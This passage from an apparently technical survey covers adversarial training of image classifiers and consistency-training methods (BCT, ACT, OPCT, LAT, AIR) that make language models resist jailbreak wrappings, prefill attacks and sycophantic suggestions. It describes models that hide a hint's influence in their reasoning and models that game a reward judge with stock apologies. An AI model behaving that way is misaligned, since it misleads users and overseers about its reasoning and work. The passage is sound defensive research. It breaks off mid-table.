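Yang and colleagues then proved that a perfect classifier exists for such data. Suppose any two images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and the classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. An attack that moves an image by less than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the label stays correct. For CIFAR-10, $r$ is 0.106, or 27/255, more than three times the usual limit on an attack. In the data of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the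 classes overlap, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the weak features can take any value. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic. *OCCAM* (2024) reports similar separation between classes in Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

The measurements are good evidence against the claim that image classes are too close together, but they don't show that a network can learn the classifier in the proof. That classifier requires every possible image of each class, whereas a real one has only a sample. For a fixed set of well-separated test images, even a lookup table would be accurate and robust. An accurate and robust classifier may exist, but real networks could still depend on fragile patterns for their last few points of accuracy, which they would then lose under adversarial training.

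### Too few examples

Limited training data could explain why networks fall short of this ideal. Yang and colleagues found that a PGD-trained network on CIFAR-10 classified 99.8% of clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of clean test images. Under attack, its accuracy was about 93% on the training images and 44% on the test images. The network had nearly achieved its objective on the training images, and most of its failure was in generalising to new ones.

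Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to reduce overfitting, narrowed the gap. On SVHN, it raised a TRADES network's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout scored 96.7% on clean images. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised clean accuracy by about one point and accuracy under attack by about two and a half points.

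Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, explain how extra training examples can reduce accuracy even when all their labels are correct. Their simplest case is a model that predicts a number as a weighted sum of three features. Suppose the correct weights on the first two features are 1 and 0. A single training example, $(0,0,1)$, determines the third weight but not the first two. The training method picks the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets the first two to 0.

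Now add the example $(1,1,0)$, whose correct value is 1. The smallest weights that fit are ½ and ½. The first weight is now closer to the truth, but the second was right before and is now wrong. If the features vary independently around zero with variances $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the expected squared error changes from

$$\lambda_1 \quad\text{to}\quad \tfrac{1}{4}(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)$$

which is an increase whenever $\lambda_2$ is more than three times $\lambda_1$. With variances of 1 and 10, the error rises from 1 to 2.75. Further varied examples would determine all three weights and remove the error. On this account the cost in clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10.

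They also tested a remedy called robust self-training, which uses unlabelled images:

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images.
2. Use it to guess labels for the unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network on both sets, with attacks, treating the guesses as correct.

In linear regression without noise, a version of this method provably never has a higher clean error than ordinary training. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 500,000 unlabelled photographs.

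| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary, with guessed labels | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Consistency penalty alone on unlabelled images | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images raised both accuracies of the PGD network. They also helped the ordinary network, so a fair comparison uses networks trained on the same data. The gap in clean accuracy between such networks fell from 7.9 to 4.6 points. Lack of data therefore seems to explain a good part of the loss, though this experiment doesn't show whether more data would remove the rest.

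The consistency penalty used the same unlabelled photographs without guessed labels, and only trained the network to give the same output on each photograph and its attacked version. Clean accuracy was slightly lower than with TRADES on the labelled images alone. The improvement in the other rows evidently needed reasonable guessed labels as well as consistent outputs.

### When adversarial training improves clean accuracy

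Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when they used only a small number of training images, especially on handwritten digits. As they added more images, the benefit shrank and then became a loss. This is surprising if lack of data causes much of the loss of accuracy, since one might then expect adversarial training to do the most damage when data are scarcest. With few examples, however, an ordinary network may not learn even the invariances it needs for clean images, so training that supplies some of them can help.

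The effect on clean accuracy also depends on the kind of change. Raghunathan and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on pictures rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to about a tenth of their width. An ordinary network scored 94.6% on clean images. Training on the most damaging of ten random changes to each picture raised this to 95.0%, and raised accuracy against such changes from 0.2% to 73.9%. Objects in ordinary photographs appear at different angles and positions, so a network that learns to ignore these differences should also do better on unaltered test images. Training on a single random change gave 95.1% clean accuracy, so choosing the most damaging change improved robustness but not clean accuracy.

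Training on small worst-case changes doesn't always reduce accuracy either. Virtual adversarial training lowered the error on clean CIFAR-10 images, and AdvProp left clean accuracy on ImageNet almost unchanged. Yi and colleagues' text classifiers also became more accurate, although they were tested on texts from new sources.

### Larger models and current records

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested how far more data and larger networks can go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, which they produced with image generators. They then fitted the loss with a formula that researchers also use for language models:

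$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training images. $E$ is the loss that remains no matter how large $N$ and $D$ become. In their version, $B$ and $E$ also depend on how closely the artificial images resemble real ones.

Their best network, trained on 500 million samples, reached 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy. The previous record for robust accuracy was about 71%. Both of the new figures are far above those of Mądry and colleagues' network, so the two accuracies can rise together. But robust accuracy grows slowly, and the formula predicts that it would level off near 90% even with unlimited artificial images of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. The record network used more than $10^{21}$,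 so the estimate extrapolates over almost nine orders of magnitude, and a better training method could change it completely.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of all 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench with that of ordinary networks. The table lists the most robust model in each of its four rankings. The last column gives the average loss of clean accuracy across all models in the ranking, relative to ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

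| Test | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, per-pixel limit 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean limit 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, per-pixel limit 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, per-pixel limit 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

These are the best results in RobustBench, whose newest models date from 2024, so better ones may exist elsewhere. CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes. Its larger loss of clean accuracy fits the idea that networks have too few examples of each class, though the task is also harder in other ways.

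The averages include old and weak models, and the newer ones do better. On ImageNet, adversarially trained models published in 2019 averaged 62.6% clean accuracy, while those published in 2024 averaged 77.4%. The leading CIFAR-10 model is about two points below the 95.3% to 96.0% that Bunzel lists for ordinary networks of the same family. Some of that progress comes from training data that the ordinary networks didn't have, so a comparison with equal data would probably show a larger gap in clean accuracy.

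Bunzel found only two robust models that beat their ordinary counterparts in clean accuracy, each by 0.4 points. Half of the comparisons use a related network because nobody had published an ordinary result for the exact design, so a lead this small is weak evidence of a real gain. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, had the smallest loss on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, 0.1 points. Anyone with enough compute to run two networks may therefore be able to avoid most of the loss.

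Better data and training have raised clean and robust accuracy together on photographs for years, so the evidence does not support a fixed trade-off between them. But at any given time, the network with the highest clean accuracy has been an ordinarily trained one, and developers who want robustness still have to give up some clean accuracy.

### When the right answer changes

Robust accuracy counts the original label as correct however the attack has changed the picture. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes that make that label wrong while the model keeps its old answer. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, which changes the model's answer but not the right one. A model with this weakness is excessively invariant. Jacobsen and colleagues described the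 problem in 2019 for changes of any size that leave a network's internal features the same, and Tramèr and colleagues restricted it to changes within a stated limit.

They used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks could withstand large changes. To alter a digit, their program searched the training set for the most similar picture of a different digit, after trying small rotations and shifts to line the two up. It then changed the original towards that picture as far as a set limit allowed. One version could change a small number of pixels by any amount, and its successful attacks changed 26 of the 784 pixels on average. Another could change every pixel by up to 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

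Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the altered digit agreed on a new label.

| Attack | Pictures that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A few pixels, any amount | 55% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4, automatic | 37% |
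| Every pixel by up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Next, Tramèr and colleagues gave the relabelled pictures to several networks and measured how often each one agreed with the people.

| Attack | Ordinary network | PGD, per-pixel limit 0.3 | PGD, Euclidean limit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, any amount | 80% | 56% | 27% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 5% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 19% |

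In every row, the robust networks agreed with people less often than the ordinary one did. The percentages for the 0.3 attack are based on few pictures, because people relabelled only about a fifth of those it produced. The attack made no use of the networks, so an attacker who targeted a particular one could presumably do more damage.

The clearest failure came from a network whose developers had proved that it would give at least 87% of test digits their original label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatically altered pictures, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even for pictures that no longer showed the original digit.

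### Why a larger perturbation set makes this worse

For each image $x$, let $\epsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that turns it into a recognisable picture of another class. If the training limit is below $\epsilon^*(x)$, the model can give the same answer over the whole permitted set and be right. If the limit is above $\epsilon^*(x)$, the set contains a picture of another class, which a model that is perfectly robust around $x$ must misclassify. As the limit grows, it exceeds $\epsilon^*(x)$ for more images. In the hand-altered digits, a limit of 0.3 was enough to change the right answer for 26%, and 0.4 for 88%.

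A smaller limit reduces this danger, but larger changes that don't alter the class can still cause errors. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, a change of Euclidean length 19 to an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch can replace the bird with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A model should respond to the pineapple and ignore the noise, but no limit on Euclidean length can separate the two. A measure of distance that always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes would solve the problem, but building one is as hard as the original task, because anyone who had it could classify every image perfectly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

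Experiments by Tramèr and colleagues fit this argument. As they raised the per-pixel training limit in steps from 0 to 0.4, the networks' labels for the altered digits matched people's labels less and less often. Even networks trained with limits below 0.1 matched them less often than an ordinary network did. A network trained at 0.2 was also more vulnerable than an ordinary network to changes of 0.3 and above. On MNIST, then, the harmful invariance extended further beyond the training limit than useful robustness does, since a network trained at 0.3 has very little resistance to ordinary attacks of 0.4.

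Clean accuracy doesn't measure the harm of too much invariance, because the test set doesn't contain the altered pictures. Yang and colleagues found that MNIST training images with different labels are at least 0.737 apart. By their theorem, a classifier could keep each digit's label the same under any change smaller than about 0.37 and still make no mistakes on clean digits. But people gave a fifth to a quarter of the digits a different label after changes of only 0.3. The classes in the dataset are well separated because it doesn't include the ambiguous digits that lie between them.

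Tramèr and colleagues use a small model to explain what an overly robust network learns. One feature, with value +0.5 or −0.5, determines the true label. A second feature, with value +1 or −1, is almost unrelated to the label in general but matches it 99% of the time in a tidied-up dataset. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.99 can reverse the sign of the first but not the second. A classifier that uses only the second feature therefore has 99% robust accuracy on the dataset, although it ignores the feature that determines the true label. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 and is robust to changes of 0.4, but a thickly drawn 3 could have just as many. Adversarial training can favour a large spurious background over the small details of an animal by the same mechanism.

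One remedy is to add truly irrelevant changes to the training. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on digits that an attacker first rotated and shifted slightly, then altered pixel by pixel. These networks agreed with people more often than networks trained on pixel changes alone, but they still did worse than an ordinary network when the limit on each pixel's change was large.

### Photographs at the standard limit

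The usual limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 is much smaller than 0.3, and most people would expect it to leave every photograph recognisable. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on the 2,629 test images for which an attack had fooled their best network. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, labelled the attacked versions. The three people then labelled the originals.

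The people were on average 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals. If they would have been right on every image the network classified correctly, their accuracy over the whole attacked test set would be about 90%, close to the ceiling the scaling formula predicts. The researchers judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because fewer than two of the four labellers gave the original label and none gave it with high confidence. On 39% of these images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. When the researchers removed the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rose from 73.7% to 79.5%.

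Three labellers from the same team are a small sample, and CIFAR-10 pictures are so tiny that people misread some of them even without an attack. Still, the result suggests that about 7% of the test images change their apparent class within the standard limit, even though CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are at least 54/255 apart. Some of the answers counted as errors when measuring robust accuracy are therefore reasonable, because the attacked image no longer fits its original label. Early results from Bartoldson and colleagues indicate that attacks during training can produce such images too. The training objective then rewards the network for giving them their original labels.

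## How language models are trained to answer alike across prompts

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to give every altered picture its original label. A request to a language model often has many good answers, so there may be no single correct answer to use as a label. Most methods instead use the model's own answer to the plain request as the target, and train the model to answer the same way when other text surrounds the request.

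### One objective for many methods

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general goal as

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\Big[d\big(f_\theta(x,\tau_1),\,f_\theta(x,\tau_2)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a request, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are two ways of presenting it. The function $f_\theta$ gives whatever should agree, such as the model's output or internal activations, and $d$ measures the disagreement. The loss is the expected disagreement between two versions of the same request. The second term of TRADES has the same form, except that it uses the worst permitted change rather than averaging over changes.

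In their position paper, Pres and colleagues argue that adversarial robustness, sycophancy and factual consistency are special cases of one problem. Ordinary training scores each answer by itself, but a sycophantic answer can look reasonable until someone compares it with the model's answer to the same question framed differently. They propose training models to raise the average of a consistency function $\phi$, which is 0 if a pair of answers is consistent and −1 if it isn't.

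Scoring a model by whether its sampled answers agree rewards certainty as well as invariance. Suppose a model answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, whether or not the user suggests B. Two answers, one sampled with the suggestion and one without, agree only 52% of the time. Another model answers A 90% of the time without the suggestion and 60% of the time with it, and otherwise answers B. Its answers agree 58% of the time, so it scores better even though the suggestion sways it. The distance between a model's answer probabilities on the two prompts would be zero for the first model and positive for the second.

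Pres and colleagues discuss the objection that training models to answer alike only moves the difficulty from specifying good answers to specifying which prompts should get matching ones. They reply that judging whether two answers agree is usually easier than writing the right answer. That seems true of exam questions, but deciding which prompts should match can be harder. In one of Africa and Mani's training pairs, the clean prompt asks what to do with a small emergency fund, and the wrapped one adds that the user will take significant risks for higher returns. A good adviser might still recommend caution but would probably not give exactly the same answer.

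As with images, a model could satisfy a consistency penalty by giving the same unhelpful answer to every prompt. Pres and colleagues suggest adding an ordinary objective that rewards helpfulness, or limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point. Many methods also use a frozen copy of the original model to compute the clean-prompt side of the comparison. Its answers differ from question to question, so a uniform answer would not match them.

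### Where the wrappings and the targets come from

Words cannot be changed by small amounts the way pixel values can, so developers usually collect prompt wrappings in advance, from templates or existing jailbreaks. Training then lowers the average loss over this collection, as it does with randomly augmented images.

Irpan and colleagues give two reasons to take training targets from the model itself instead of a fixed set of answers. A fixed set becomes outdated when the developer changes what the model should refuse, and training a newer model on an older one's answers can make it perform worse. They found clear signs of the second problem in their sycophancy experiments but mixed evidence in their jailbreak experiments, where the older model was only one generation behind.

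Irpan and colleagues kept only harmful requests that the model refused when asked plainly but fulfilled when they were wrapped in a jailbreak prompt, so that every target in their jailbreak training was a refusal. This left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model.

### Fine-tuning on the clean answer

The simplest method is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They wanted to correct step-by-step reasoning that leaves out its real cause. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 reasoned that oil spills reduce the nutrients available to plants, which supported option A. When the prompt favoured option B, it instead reasoned that oil breaks down and adds nutrients. Either argument might convince a reader, and models rarely mention that a hint influenced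 them.

The training works as follows.

1. Give the model a clean question and sample an answer with its reasoning.
2. Add text to the question that favours one option, chosen at random.
3. Fine-tune the model to produce the answer from step 1 when it gets the prompt from step 2.

The loss is the usual one for fine-tuning on text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCT}}=-\sum_t \log p_\theta\big(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde{x}\big),\qquad y\sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)$$

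where $x$ is the clean prompt, $\tilde{x}$ the wrapped one, $y_t$ the token at position $t$ of the answer, and $\theta_0$ the weights before training. Nobody has to know the correct answer. This is useful when wrong reasoning is coherent enough that a human reviewer might miss the error.

Because the choice in step 2 is random, the suggestion is sometimes right. If it were always wrong, the model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests, and its answers would still depend on the user's opinion. Chua and colleagues also had GPT-4 write 64 paraphrases of the suggestion, added a negated version, and varied where the suggestion appeared in the prompt. Half of their 20,000 training examples were ordinary instructions with the model's own responses, to preserve its ability to follow instructions.

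Training a model further on its own answers could change its behaviour even without wrapped prompts. Chua and colleagues therefore trained a control model on the same amount of text, using clean prompts with clean answers. Only an improvement beyond this control is evidence that pairing the prompts matters.

### Matching internal states

Irpan and colleagues asked whether a model would also resist suggestions if its internal state were the same as on the clean prompt. Before training anything, they tested this on Gemma 2 2B with activation patching. They recorded the model's activations on a clean question at every layer and every token of the prompt. Then they ran the model on the wrapped question, replaced its activations with the recorded ones, and let it generate its answer as usual.

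The model avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time with patching and 49% without it. Patching a single layer in the middle of the network gave only 65%. Irpan and colleagues concluded that matching activations can reduce sycophancy, and that it works better over all layers than over one.

Patching requires the clean prompt, which isn't available when a real user sends a wrapped one. Activation consistency training (ACT) tries to build the same effect into the weights:

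$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACT}}=\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(\tilde{x})-\mathrm{sg}\big(h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x)\big)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the residual stream, the signal passed from layer to layer, at token $t$ and layer $l$. The stop-gradient $\mathrm{sg}$ treats the clean activations as constants, so training moves only the wrapped activations. On the same model, ACT raised the rate of avoiding the suggested answer to 64%, compared with 86% for patching. The trained weights evidently reproduced the clean state only partly, or less reliably on new questions.

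The average includes only the tokens that the two prompts share at their end. For example, if one prompt puts "I like answer A, but what do you think?" before an arithmetic problem, the shared tokens are those of the problem and its answer options. Training on all token positions made the model's behaviour diverge.

Gautam and colleagues added two methods that compare other parts of the network. MLPCT compares the units inside each layer's MLP block, which processes each token separately. AttCT compares how each attention head distributes its weight over the tokens:

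$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MLPCT}}=\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[1-\frac{\tilde{h}_{t,l}\cdot h_{t,l}}{\|\tilde{h}_{t,l}\|\,\|h_{t,l}\|}\right]\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AttCT}}=\mathbb{E}_{t,l,k}\Big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(A_{t,l,k}\,\|\,\tilde{A}_{t,l,k}\big)\Big]$$

In the first formula, $h$ and $\tilde{h}$ are the MLP activations on the clean and wrapped prompts. The loss depends only on the angle between them, so doubling every activation doesn't change it, whereas ACT would penalise the doubling. In the second, $A$ and $\tilde{A}$ are the attention weights of head $k$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when two distributions are the same and never exceeds $\log 2$, even if one gives no weight to a word that the other does.

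In these experiments, Gautam and colleagues trained only small additions to the attention weights and left the MLP weights frozen. MLPCT therefore has to change the information that attention passes to the MLP blocks, so that the frozen blocks produce the same activations as on the clean prompt.

All three internal methods are weak against text added after the shared part of a prompt. A language model reads from left to right, so its state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Text added later leaves the earlier states unchanged, so the loss on them is already zero. Irpan and colleagues note that ACT is less effective against jailbreaks that add text at the end. The problem is worse for prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. The prompt is then the same with and without the attack, and Gautam and colleagues found that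 the internal losses contributed almost nothing to training. BCT still works against prefill attacks because its loss applies to the answer.

### Scoring the model's own attempts

BCT trains on text that the original model wrote in response to the clean prompt. In use, the model continues from its own words, which may already have gone wrong. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that such fixed examples lead models to memorise surface wording. In their method, OPCT, the model being trained (the student) answers the wrapped prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model (the teacher) then computes how likely each word of that answer would have been after the clean prompt. The difference for each token is

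$$\delta_t=\log \pi_\theta\big(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde{x}\big)-\log \pi_T\big(y_t\mid y_{<t},x\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. If the student gives a token 80% and the teacher gives it 10%, $\delta_t$ is 2.08, and training makes the token less likely. If the student gives it 20% and the teacher 60%, $\delta_t$ is −1.10, and training makes it more likely. Averaged over the student's answers, the sum of these differences is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the student's distribution to the teacher's.

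BCT minimises the same kind of divergence in the opposite direction, because it averages over the original model's answers. Both divergences are zero when the two distributions match, but they rank imperfect models differently. Suppose a harmful request has only three possible responses. The first row shows the original model's probability of giving each response when the request is plain, and the other rows show the probabilities for two hypothetical models when the request is wrapped.

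| | Short refusal | Explained refusal | Compliance | BCT divergence | OPCT divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, clean prompt | 50% | 49% | 1% | | |
| Model that rarely explains | 85% | 14% | 1% | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Model that often complies | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.18 | 0.43 |

BCT's divergence is lower for the model that complies a fifth of the time, because that model still often gives both kinds of refusal. OPCT's divergence is lower for the model that almost never complies. OPCT's ranking is clearly better for safety, because fulfilling harmful requests is worse than losing some variety in refusals.

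OPCT may give a weaker signal later in an answer, because the teacher scores each word given everything the student has already written. If the student has begun to comply, the teacher may also score compliance highly, since models tend to continue an answer the way it began. Prefill attacks rely on this tendency. Much of the correction probably falls on the first few words. That may be enough, since a model that starts with a refusal rarely needs correcting afterwards.

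Han and colleagues also used the method with the longer prompt given to the teacher. In one example, a user asks for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old child. Only the teacher's prompt includes a warning that children under two should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes, so the student learns to raise a danger that its own prompt doesn't mention. The method can only teach behaviour that the teacher shows under some prompt. It also takes more compute than BCT, because each step requires new answers from the student and a pass through the teacher for each one.

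### Searching for the worst internal state

Latent adversarial training (LAT) brings back the search for a worst case. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network into a first part $f_{\theta_1}$, which turns the input into a hidden state, and a second part $g_{\theta_2}$, which turns the hidden state into an output. The attack changes the hidden state:

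$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\;\ell\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Hidden states are lists of numbers, so projected gradient descent works on them as it does on pixels. The target $y_i$ is a desirable response from the training data instead of the model's own answer to the clean prompt, which makes LAT closer to the min-max objective for images than to BCT.

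Casper and colleagues hope that failures which are hard to trigger with words are easier to trigger by changing the hidden state, where the model represents concepts in a more compact and abstract form. They don't expect a real attacker to change the hidden state directly. Many of the altered states will never arise from any real text, so the model has to withstand more in training than it would in use. The training may also be too weak, because a new jailbreak may shift the hidden state by more than $\epsilon$.

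LAT and ACT reduce different parts of the same effect. If a wrapping changes the hidden state $h$ only a little, the change in output is approximately

$$f(\tilde{x})-f(x)\;\approx\;\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\,\big(h(\tilde{x})-h(x)\big)$$

ACT makes the second factor small for the wrappings in its training set. LAT lowers the model's sensitivity to damaging changes of the hidden state, whichever wrapping causes them, so it needs no list of wrappings. But someone has to choose the layer and the size of the perturbation. Casper and colleagues found that the results were sensitive to the choice of layer and that the right size was hard to determine. They settled on layer 4 of 32 for Llama 2 7B.

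The attacks in early latent adversarial training (LAT) only try to raise the loss. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later, targeted version, in which the attack steers the hidden state towards a particular harmful behaviour. This focuses the search on states that developers already worry about, but makes the method less general, and generality was part of the motivation for LAT.

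### Keeping the trusted version fixed

Sometimes two versions of a request can't have matching answers because they call for different formats. For example, a multiple-choice question about a dangerous request and a role-play containing the same request both test whether the model recognises the danger, but one calls for a letter and the other for a paragraph. Instead of requiring matching answers, developers can require the model to do equally well on both versions, which is the loss-level form of invariance.

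Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, do this with reinforcement learning, where the model tries out answers and receives rewards. A simple rule can check the multiple-choice answer. Judging the paragraph takes another model, whose scores are noisier and easier to exploit. They call the checkable version the anchor and define the risk $R$ of each version as its average reward with the sign reversed. With the variance penalty from V-REx, the objective for an anchor $a$ and an open-ended version $o$ is

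$$\tfrac{1}{2}(R_a+R_o)+\tfrac{\lambda}{4}(R_a-R_o)^2$$

The penalty treats both versions alike, so the model can reduce it by getting worse at the anchor. Suppose the anchor has a risk of 0.1 and the open-ended version a risk of 0.5, and $\lambda$ is 5. The objective is then 0.50. If the anchor's risk rises to 0.3 and nothing else changes, the objective falls to 0.45. In general, raising the anchor's risk pays off when

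$$\lambda>\frac{1}{R_o-R_a}$$

which is 2.5 here. Wang and colleagues prove that, above this threshold, the weights can usually move in a direction that lowers the objective and worsens the anchor.

Whether training raises the anchor's risk to lower the open-ended risk depends on how the two tasks are related. At $\lambda=5$, a gradient step pushes the open-ended risk down three times as hard as it pushes the anchor's risk up. Both tasks improve if they benefit from the same weight changes, but the anchor gets worse if they depend on unrelated weights.

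Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR) removes the upward push with a stop-gradient:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(R_a+R_o)+\lambda\big(R_o-\mathrm{sg}[R_a]\big)^2$$

Each training step treats the anchor's risk in the penalty as a constant, so the penalty directly changes only the open-ended risk. The first term still pushes the anchor's risk down, but because both tasks share the same weights, the anchor's risk can still rise as a side effect.

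The model writes several answers to each version, and the gap between the average rewards sets the strength of the penalty. If the open-ended answers earn less than the anchor, training reinforces the rewarded ones. If they earn more, training makes them less likely, on the assumption that the model has found a way to exploit the judge. This assumption could be wrong when the open-ended version is easier, and AIR would then penalise real skill. The comparison also requires rewards on the same scale.

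One experiment supports the assumption in an extreme case. Wang and colleagues rewarded open-ended answers merely for containing phrases such as "I am sorry". Models trained with and without AIR both learned to get this reward, but only the model trained with AIR showed real safety gains under a stricter judge. In the main experiments, training with V-REx gave worse results on safety and moral questions than training without a penalty, and made little difference on mathematics, where most answers can be checked. This fits Wang and colleagues' account of the symmetric penalty.

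The theorem may not explain those results. Wang and colleagues gave AIR a weight of only 0.0008. If V-REx had a similar weight, the two versions would have to differ by more than 1,000 in average reward to pass the threshold, but rewards for open-ended safety answers ranged from −2 to 3.75. This comparison is rough because the practical loss scales its terms differently from the loss in the proof.

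### Evidence that BCT and ACT change models differently

In Irpan and colleagues' training curves, neither BCT nor ACT did much to lower the other's loss, which was the first sign that the two methods work differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash also explained its refusals more after ACT than after BCT, and it more often played along with a role-play while withholding the harmful content. Irpan and colleagues suggest that BCT may reduce variety because it trains on specific words.

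Gautam and colleagues extended the comparison to all four of their methods. Training with ACT, MLPCT or AttCT also lowered the losses used by the other two, while training with BCT mostly lowered only its own loss. They then gave the original Gemma 3 4B and its four trained versions the same 300 questions with misleading suggestions, and calculated the average shift in activations from each method. The three internal methods, ACT, MLPCT and AttCT, shifted the activations in similar directions. BCT's shift was unrelated to theirs in the attention and MLP outputs, and pointed partly the opposite way in deeper layers.

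All four methods nevertheless worked through the residual stream. Blocking the shift there at any one middle layer removed nearly all of their effect. For the internal methods, copying the activation from a single middle layer into the original model recovered 78% of the accuracy gain on questions where training had corrected a sycophantic answer. Gautam and colleagues conclude that BCT also works through the residual stream but makes a different correction from the other methods.

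Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, found further similarities between the methods. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions with BCT, ACT, AttCT and a fourth method, RMCT, which uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the suggested option about as often with the suggestion as without it. They then examined a small group of attention heads that carry a suggestion from the prompt to the answer.

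After training, most of the errors that suggestions still caused came through this pathway. Resetting these heads to their values on the clean prompt corrected 60% to 91% of those errors, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. To find where the improvement came from, Gupta and colleagues copied the trained attention weights into the original model, one block of layers at a time. For ACT and AttCT, most of the improvement came from layers before these heads. The same was true of BCT on Gemma but not on Llama.

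These findings are compatible with Gautam and colleagues' results, because two methods can shift a model's activations in different directions and both leave the original pathway in place. Gautam and colleagues analysed only one trained version per method, so some of the differences they measured could be specific to those training runs. BCT and ACT clearly change a model's internals in different ways, but there is much less evidence that they teach it different things about suggestions.

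In Gupta and colleagues' tests, all four methods reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones. On questions that the model got wrong by itself, the two reductions differed by at most seven percentage points. This happens because a model can minimise each method's loss by ignoring the suggestion altogether. Gupta and colleagues also tried BCT targets that took into account whether the suggestion was correct, but this mostly weakened the training's effect and did not teach the model to tell correct suggestions from wrong ones.

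## How far prompt invariance reaches beyond the training prompts

A model that learns to ignore "I like answer A" may have learned to disregard users' opinions in general, or only sentences like that one. The difference becomes clearer in tests further from the training prompts, which range from new questions with familiar suggestions to adaptive attackers and other kinds of misbehaviour. Side effects matter as much as gains in robustness, because a model can also pass a safety test by refusing everything or losing the ability to answer.

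### New questions with familiar suggestions

Irpan and colleagues trained models on questions from three collections and tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The user's suggestions took the same general form in training and testing. In each cell of the table, the first figure is how often the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, and the second is its accuracy when the user suggested nothing.

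| Model | Untrained | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% / 76.9% | 80.0% / 78.7% | 82.4% / 77.7% |
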